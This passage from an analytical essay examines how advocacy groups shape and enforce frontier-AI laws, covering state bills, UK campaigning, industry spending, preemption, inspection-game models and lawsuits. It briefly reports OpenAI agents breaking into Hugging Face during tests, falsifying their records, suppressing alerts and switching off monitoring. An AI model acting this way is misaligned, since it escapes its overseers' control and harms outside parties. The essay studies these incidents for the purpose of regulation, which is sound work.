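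That is a large effect for a few dozen phone calls, which a small group could make. But the bill had an easily understood purpose, and no rich industry opposed it. A group asking for audits of AI companies would find its purpose harder to explain and would face better-funded opponents. Together, the experiments suggest that an outsider's facts have more influence when a trusted staff member or a voter passes them on. They provide little evidence about whether a whole campaign produces a law, since nobody can assign AI laws to states at random.

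### Four bills and the audit that came back

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The effort began with a Californian bill that failed. This section traces that bill's requirement for an independent audit, in which an outside organisation checks a developer's safety practices.

| Bill | Outcome | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yearly, from 2026 |
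| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | None |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, July 2026 | Yearly, from 2028 |

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California lets outside organisations sponsor a bill, meaning they help write it and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to guard against catastrophic misuse, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for a yearly audit. In August 2024, to get the bill through the Assembly, Wiener gave up a proposed state agency for frontier models and most of the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before they had caused harm. The audit requirement stayed in the bill,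 and both houses passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections, while Newsom said the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

Newsom asked a panel of academics for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on its report. Encode Justice, by then called Encode, had about three full-time staff. It sponsored the new bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. An early version would have started audits in 2030, but Wiener dropped them before the final vote. SB 53 still requires large developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a *safety framework*, a statement of which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic endorsed the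 bill and OpenAI raised concerns about it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and in February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits could return under the next governor.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly and Encode and other groups campaigned for, also lost an audit requirement before the legislature passed it in June 2025. The version that passed went further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because it required companies to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, as Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to drop that requirement and replace much of the text with wording close to SB 53's.

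Illinois then became the first state to require independent audits every year. Its SB 315 won votes from both parties and support from safety advocates and industry, according to the National Law Review. Auditors will send their full reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and companies will publish a summary. The audits do not start until 1 January 2028. They test whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company that promises less will find them easier to pass.

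A similar bill failed in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and a House committee approved his bill without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding about presidents, although their figures concern federal policy. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

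### What would have happened without the groups

State legislators noticed AI without prompting from small groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. Many dealt with deepfakes, chatbots or automated decisions about jobs and loans, and the people affected by these can complain to their representatives. Catastrophic risk from a handful of very large models has no such constituency, and a legislator who wanted to regulate it in early 2024 would have had little legislation to copy. The groups that sponsored SB 1047 probably made the most difference here, by supplying expertise that Wiener's office lacked.

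SB 1047, the Illinois law, Fiefia's bill and the main federal bill all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This shared threshold is weak evidence that the people who drafted SB 1047 influenced the other measures, because President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same number in October 2023. The sequence of events is stronger evidence. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to his panel, the panel led to SB 53, and New York's governor then used SB 53 as her model. Without SB 1047, California might still have acted, but probably later.

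The Illinois legislature normally finishes its spring session by the end of May, so it almost certainly voted on its law before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. By the time the public heard about that attack, three states already had laws or finished bills. If no group had campaigned, legislators would probably have written something that autumn, in a hurry and with the companies as their main source of advice. A reasonable guess is that the groups brought the first laws forward by a year or two and focused them more on catastrophe. They did not get the liability rules they first wanted, and they got the audits only after two years, in a different state.

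### ControlAI and the difference between a signature and a law

ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to sign a short statement that calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and says that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest account of the campaign. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

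By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after starting with no contacts, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 signatories. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split about equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting signed as a result of it. Supporters also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in only about five to ten signatures.

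About three of the organisation's 9 to 15 employees worked on the British campaign, for a total of four person-years. This works out to about 31 signatures per adviser per year. Assuming an adviser costs £100,000 a year including overheads, each signature cost about £3,200. Counting all the organisation's staff would raise the figure to between £9,600 and £16,000, but this would overstate the cost because they also worked in other countries and on other projects.

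ControlAI's success rate of nearly half is not comparable with the veteran's failure in the experiment by Camp and colleagues. ControlAI had no control group, and a politician who accepts a meeting about extinction may already be inclined to sign. The requests also differed. A British backbencher, a member without a government post, can endorse a general statement without committing to any particular clause or cost.

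Some signatures led to action in Parliament. ControlAI helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter, draft an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it in March 2026. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and monitor the resources needed to build it. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. The government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

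After that reply, the bill will probably fail. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a legislator without the government's support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law. Two campaigns that lgonza uses for comparison show that parliamentarians' signatures don't reliably lead to a law. Zero Hour, a small climate group, has gained the support of 246 parliamentarians since 2020, but its bill has not passed. Friends of the Earth launched a campaign for a climate law in May 2005 and won the signatures of 412 MPs, and the government announced a bill after eighteen months. Friends of the Earth had more than a hundred staff, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

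Ministers decide what the government supports, and the industry has much better access to them. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The department in charge of AI policy held nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else.

Burnham has since moved some way towards the campaigners' position. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, which may have helped. But Burnham cited the government's own AI Security Institute and spoke after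 a summer of break-ins by AI agents, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to ControlAI.

### How the industry answered

In 2025 investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*, which are American funds that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It wanted one light federal rule in place of state laws. Its founding donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of its first two advertisements attacked Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Meta launched its own super PAC to oppose state AI regulation. Legislators elsewhere who were considering a bill like Bores's could see that sponsoring it might make them targets of similar advertisements.

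In 2025 OpenAI, which was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy brought one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, while the legislature was considering SB 53, which it later passed. Calvin said that OpenAI was demanding his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding its critics and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Subpoenas are ordinary in large lawsuits, but a group of three people has to stop its other work to answer one.

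According to Futurism, OpenAI also founded and funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child-safety groups around the United States to endorse a set of policies without making OpenAI's role clear. At least two groups withdrew when they found out. Incidents like this are a reason legislators might distrust a letter with many signatories, and that distrust hurts genuine small groups too.

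Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour more oversight, spent over $63 million on the 2026 elections, compared with at least $54 million by its rival Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Much of the money for oversight came from AI insiders rather than small outside groups. Public First's political committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Guardrails Alliance, another pro-regulation group, backed by tech workers, raised $11.7 million. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, names an OpenAI researcher among the individual donors. Such donors have inside knowledge and large salaries, which the people in the pessimistic argument lack.

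The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary that Bores entered. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost despite the nearly two-to-one spending advantage, which is consistent with the findings of Baumgartner and colleagues. Leading the Future also gained less than it hoped. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

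In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's win rate was higher partly because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

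Neither network should be credited with that result. Both largely stayed out of the general election after fighting each other in the primaries, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Voters were also angry about data centres, prominent billionaires and much else besides AI safety. The safety money may have reassured candidates that they could support regulation without facing Leading the Future alone. Several donors told Curi that this was their aim.

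### After the break-in

Campaigners wait for events like the attack on Hugging Face. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, House members introduced two bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks from large developers.

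Bills like these take more than two days to write. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of a broader AI law in early June, and a safety group had criticised it as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same two members sponsored the FRONTIER Act. ControlAI also used the moment. Its head, Andrea Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared a draft ban on superintelligence with congressional offices of both parties. After an event like this, legislators use whatever text already exists, so a small group has good reason to write a draft years before anyone wants it.

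In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, though it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers should have to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for signs that they might break into other people's systems. OpenAI also wanted stronger security around models during development. Both changes address failures that led to the Hugging Face attack.

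OpenAI had its own reasons for this. It would have to do much of the work anyway to avoid another scandal, and a law would make its competitors do the same work. It also wants a national standard and described state rules as a possible basis for one. Even so, a legislator can now answer an industry lobbyist by quoting OpenAI, which no small group could have arranged. After OpenAI's staff protested the campaign against Bores, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. By October, Leading the Future had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

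### Whether Congress will overrule the states

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call *preemption*. Preemption is the greatest threat to what small groups have won, because one clause in a federal law could cancel the California, New York and Illinois laws at once.

The industry has a reasonable but limited case for federal preemption. A company that operates in fifty states may face fifty definitions of an AI product, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, said at a debate on 1 December that preemption was not an end in itself and that the real question was whether the country had a consistent approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends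 on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI would spread. The argument about small companies has little force against the laws on catastrophic risk, because their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Preemption also reverses the usual roles, because the industry has to change the existing rules and the safety groups have to defend them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending existing rules is easier than changing them, and the safety groups have succeeded so far. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration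 considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state laws were already invalid where they conflicted with federal rules.

None of these measures is a statute, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, thinks the president has no power to cancel state laws. But pressure can work without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge had decided the lawsuits.

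The FRONTIER Act is now the main proposal in Congress. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of the state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would instead set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. She also plans audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

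Her version will be hard to pass even with the new majorities. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supports it, she needs four Republicans. Trump could then veto it, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The state laws therefore remain in force for now, and more may follow, since the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature in the coming session, this time as a state senator.

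## Whether a known company will obey

The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that governments cannot enforce monitoring. This is easiest to test on a company that the regulator already knows. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, openly train frontier models, so a regulator does not have to find them. Either could still decide that it would be better off breaking a monitoring rule than following it.

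### When obeying is the cheaper choice

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance and severity of punishment. By that reasoning, a company that cares only about money complies with a rule if

k < p(F + L)

where k is the cost of complying, F is the fine, and L is whatever else the company loses when its violation comes to light, such as customers or lawsuits. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that someone discovers a given violation. Complying costs k for certain, while violating costs F + L with probability p.

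Suppose a company's safety framework contains 20 controls, such as a limit on who may copy a model. An auditor comes once a year, has time to check 8 of them, picks those at random and spots 80% of the faults in the controls she checks. The chance that she finds a given fault in a given year is 8/20 × 0.8, or 0.32. If the fault stays in place and she makes a fresh selection each year, the chance that she finds it within three years is 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69. That falls to about 0.63 if the 20% she misses are faults she would never recognise, because repeat visits don't help with those.

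At a detection probability of 0.32, a fine of $1 million with no other losses deters a company only if complying costs less than $320,000. Delaying a model's release by a week for a safety test could easily cost more than that, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. To deter a company that would save $50 million by violating, the fine and other losses together have to exceed about $156 million.

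The other losses are harder to estimate and may be much larger than the fine. But customers, investors and staff can react only to what they learn, so L depends heavily on whether the regulator publishes its findings. If the regulator keeps them confidential, the company may lose little beyond the fine.

Some executives would obey without any of this, because they respect the law or don't want to sign a false statement. The condition also describes deliberate choices, so it leaves out the many failures that are not deliberate. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue without understanding what the agents' message board meant. The threat of a larger fine could have helped only if it had persuaded OpenAI months earlier to spend more on watching its agents.

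### An inspector who also chooses

So far the detection probability has been a fixed number, but a regulator decides how often to inspect based partly on how often it expects to find a violation. Game theorists call this two-player problem the *inspection game*.

Let P be the total penalty, F + L. An inspection costs the regulator c and detects an existing violation with probability d, and each detection is worth b to the regulator. If the company always complied, inspecting would waste money, so the regulator would stop. The company could then save k by violating, which would give the regulator a reason to inspect again, and the company would then have a reason to comply. If k is less than dP and c is less than db, neither side can settle on one choice. In the game's only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

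Call the probability of an inspection q. Violating then costs the company qdP on average, and it is indifferent when this equals k:

q = k / (dP)

Call the probability of a violation v. An inspection then brings the regulator vdb on average, and it is indifferent when this equals c:

v = c / (db)

The penalty appears in the first equation but not the second. Suppose complying costs $50 million, an inspection costs $500,000 and finds 80% of violations, and finding a violation is worth $5 million to the regulator.

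| | Penalty of $250 million | Penalty of $500 million | Penalty of $250 million, inspections at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Chance of a violation | 12.5% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990) that doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections and leaves the violation rate unchanged. A larger penalty means the regulator needs fewer inspections to keep the company in check, so it carries out fewer, and the public saves money on inspectors.

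Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for AI training, where one program writes answers and another selects which to check. They add a penalty for flagging a good answer by mistake, which makes the checker more reluctant and so raises the rate of bad answers. A public prosecutor who fears losing an expensive case is in a similar position. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the two sides will not generally settle at the equilibrium, so the direction of these effects is more believable than the percentages.

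The result has exceptions. If the penalty is so small that k exceeds dP, the company violates even when it is certain of an inspection, and raising the penalty far enough does change its behaviour. A $1 million fine for a violation that saves $50 million is far too small in this sense. Larger fines also reduce violations if they make a successful case more valuable to the regulator, for instance by letting it keep part of the money. If a statute fixes the number of audits, the regulator cannot cut back, and the simple condition k < p(F + L) applies again. The result also changes when a regulator faces the same company every year, because the regulator can inspect more often than one year's results would justify, to build a reputation for frequent inspection, or can threaten constant inspections after a first offence.

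A small outside group can influence c and b without any authority of its own. It can compare a company's published reports with what the company promised and send the regulator the finished analysis, which makes an investigation cheaper. It can also publish the analysis, so that a regulator who ignores it looks negligent. In the inspection game, both steps reduce violations, while a larger fine may not.

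### Audits that the company sees coming

If audits follow a fixed schedule, the company knows when it has to behave. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a score between 0 and 1 in each of twelve periods. An auditor checks four of the reports, and the company knows which four. It reports those scores truthfully and overstates the other eight by 0.05, so the auditor finds no discrepancy. This strategy stopped working when the auditor drew the dates at random and kept them private.

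Another trick in the simulation was to report on less data. The auditor has to allow for chance, and the allowance grows as the sample shrinks. For a score near 0.5, the allowance is about 0.03 with 1,000 cases and about 0.10 with 100. The auditor would therefore flag an overstatement of 0.05 in the larger sample and accept it in the smaller one. A minimum sample size prevents this but not the timing trick, so an auditor needs both remedies.

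Burnat and Davidson did not fit their simulation to any real company, so it cannot be used to estimate how common these tricks are. It suggests that an auditor should read records from the whole year and not just visit on a known date. That works only if the records are accurate, and OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify theirs.

### What four laws require

The three American state laws on catastrophic risk and the European Union's AI Act differ most in who does the checking and in the size of the fines.

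| Law | What large developers must report | Who checks | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, since January 2026 | Safety framework, risks of each new model, serious incidents within 15 days | No auditor; the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Attorney general |
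| SB 315, Illinois, mostly from January 2028 | Safety framework, risks of each new model, serious incidents within 72 hours | An independent auditor, yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Attorney general |
| AI Act, European Union, with fines since August 2026 | Technical documentation on request, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | European Commission |

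The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. A developer that breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or lies about its compliance risks a fine. Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the statute gives the office no power to enter a company or test a model, so the chance of catching a violation depends mostly on employees who speak up and outsiders who read what the company publishes.

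The company also writes the standard it has to meet. It may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This keeps k low, so the company is likely to obey even if fines are small, but it can obey such a law and still do very little about the danger. The Illinois audits have the same limit.

According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the final amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential. At a detection probability of 0.32, the original maximum would have deterred violations that saved up to $3.2 million, which is still a small sum for a frontier developer.

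Europe's fines are much larger. A developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion could owe up to $1.2 billion, an expected cost of $384 million at the same detection probability. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and it can fine a company that refuses. Businesses that build products on a model may file formal complaints about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office warnings. A campaign group has neither right, although it can write to the scientists or the office.

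Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear a reply before imposing a fine, so a power that is four months old has had little time to deter anyone. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI could use that exemption to argue that the Commission has no authority over the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

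### An intrusion outside the reporting rules

California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

The reason is the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. The first is theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, the second is a developer's loss of control of a model with the same result, and the third is a catastrophic risk that comes about, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused no such harm. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, requires no injury. But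 the deception has to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it does not count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and not their honesty, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth kind applied. But the developer is the first to judge whether it has anything to report.

A later discovery fits the fourth kind better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI also filed a report with the state, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the reports from 2027, but without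 company names.

SB 53 gives the public one direct role, reporting critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so it would help a small group to attach evidence that an official can check quickly.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A small group tested SB 53 within six weeks of its taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model at that level removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says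 that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of such ability but applied the High level as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies, compared the safety report with the framework and accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required special safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

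OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones.

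The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

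One weakness in OpenAI's position is that it was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It applied the High level for hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but it did not add the extra safeguards because indirect tests had not shown autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have added them. But the indirect tests may have been right, because a model can work on a programming task for hours and still be unable to pursue a plan of its own for weeks.

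The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making a false statement about its compliance than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. It has no such excuse for a company that fails to follow its framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. If the clarification in the safety report actually changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish the modified version and its reasons for the change.

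The Midas Project's complaint has not reached a court. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any action on the complaint since. Only Bonta can sue for the fine, so the Midas Project could do nothing more under SB 53.

The Midas Project still achieved something with few resources. It found an apparent violation by reading two public documents, and it got OpenAI to commit publicly to one reading of its framework. SB 53 had made following the framework a legal duty, and the group's work meant the attorney general's staff didn't have to spot the discrepancy themselves. But the complaint is not known to have changed how OpenAI handled GPT-5.3-Codex, and a change in the company's behavior is the first step by which the group's effort could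 reduce risk.

### Older laws with stronger powers

After the July intrusion, officials turned to general laws on consumer protection and public safety. Fifteen states, most of them led by Republicans, wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. The states said OpenAI might have broken consumer and privacy laws, but their letter was a demand, not a court order.

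California went further. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was weak. It cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger a whole community.

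OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count may include minor escapes, and not all of these incidents were attacks on other companies. Safety campaigners most want this sort of fact but cannot get it from satellite images or a public model, while Bonta's office, which had the power to demand answers, got it within months.

The same investigation shows how a company can resist. The complaint says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state called this obstruction. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed that account, telling the Associated Press that the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office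 and published detailed reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Bonta had said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, changes to OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the fines would total only $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of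 surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. A similar number of violations by OpenAI would bring fines above $156 million, the amount needed to deter a company from breaking the rules to save $50 million when the chance of detection is 0.32. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

Bonta's decision to sue is also evidence about the inspector's side of the game, because his state had reasons to be lenient. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta evidently thought a widely reported attack on another company was worth suing over anyway, but a prosecutor has much less to gain from pursuing an obscure breach of a safety framework, like the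 one the Midas Project alleged.

California also has leverage over OpenAI through 20 concessions that its attorney general and Delaware's obtained in return for letting the company restructure. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not profit, when they make decisions about safety and security. A group that finds evidence of a breach can take it to the two attorneys general, who are parties to the arrangement.

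States have also used consumer law to sue over the chatbots themselves. By November, at least eight had sued OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. Florida, the first to sue, also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A personal penalty may deter an executive even when the company could easily afford it.

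The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the US, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and then fine the company for breaking it. Anthropic nevertheless said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models, so an investigation can threaten a company even without an immediate fine.

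Outside groups can sometimes sue without waiting for an official. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy organisation, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger. Like Bonta, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices.

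A private group that sues under this law can win a court order but not a fine, and it must first show that the practice cost it money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made that easier for organisations. It held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an association could sue because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that threatened its existing mission, as long as that time was not spent preparing the lawsuit. A small AI safety group that diverted staff to deal with the effects of a company's conduct might also qualify. Persuading a judge to halt an industry's research would be far harder, but a lawsuit that gets past the first motions can force a company to hand over internal documents that campaigners could not get by asking.

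## Whether hidden research can be found

The premise that governments cannot enforce monitoring is more plausible when nobody has told the regulator where the research is. A company could run a forbidden project in an unlisted building, a government could run one on a military base, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules could move to another. The American state laws and the EU's AI Act do little about these cases because they rely mostly on developers operating openly.

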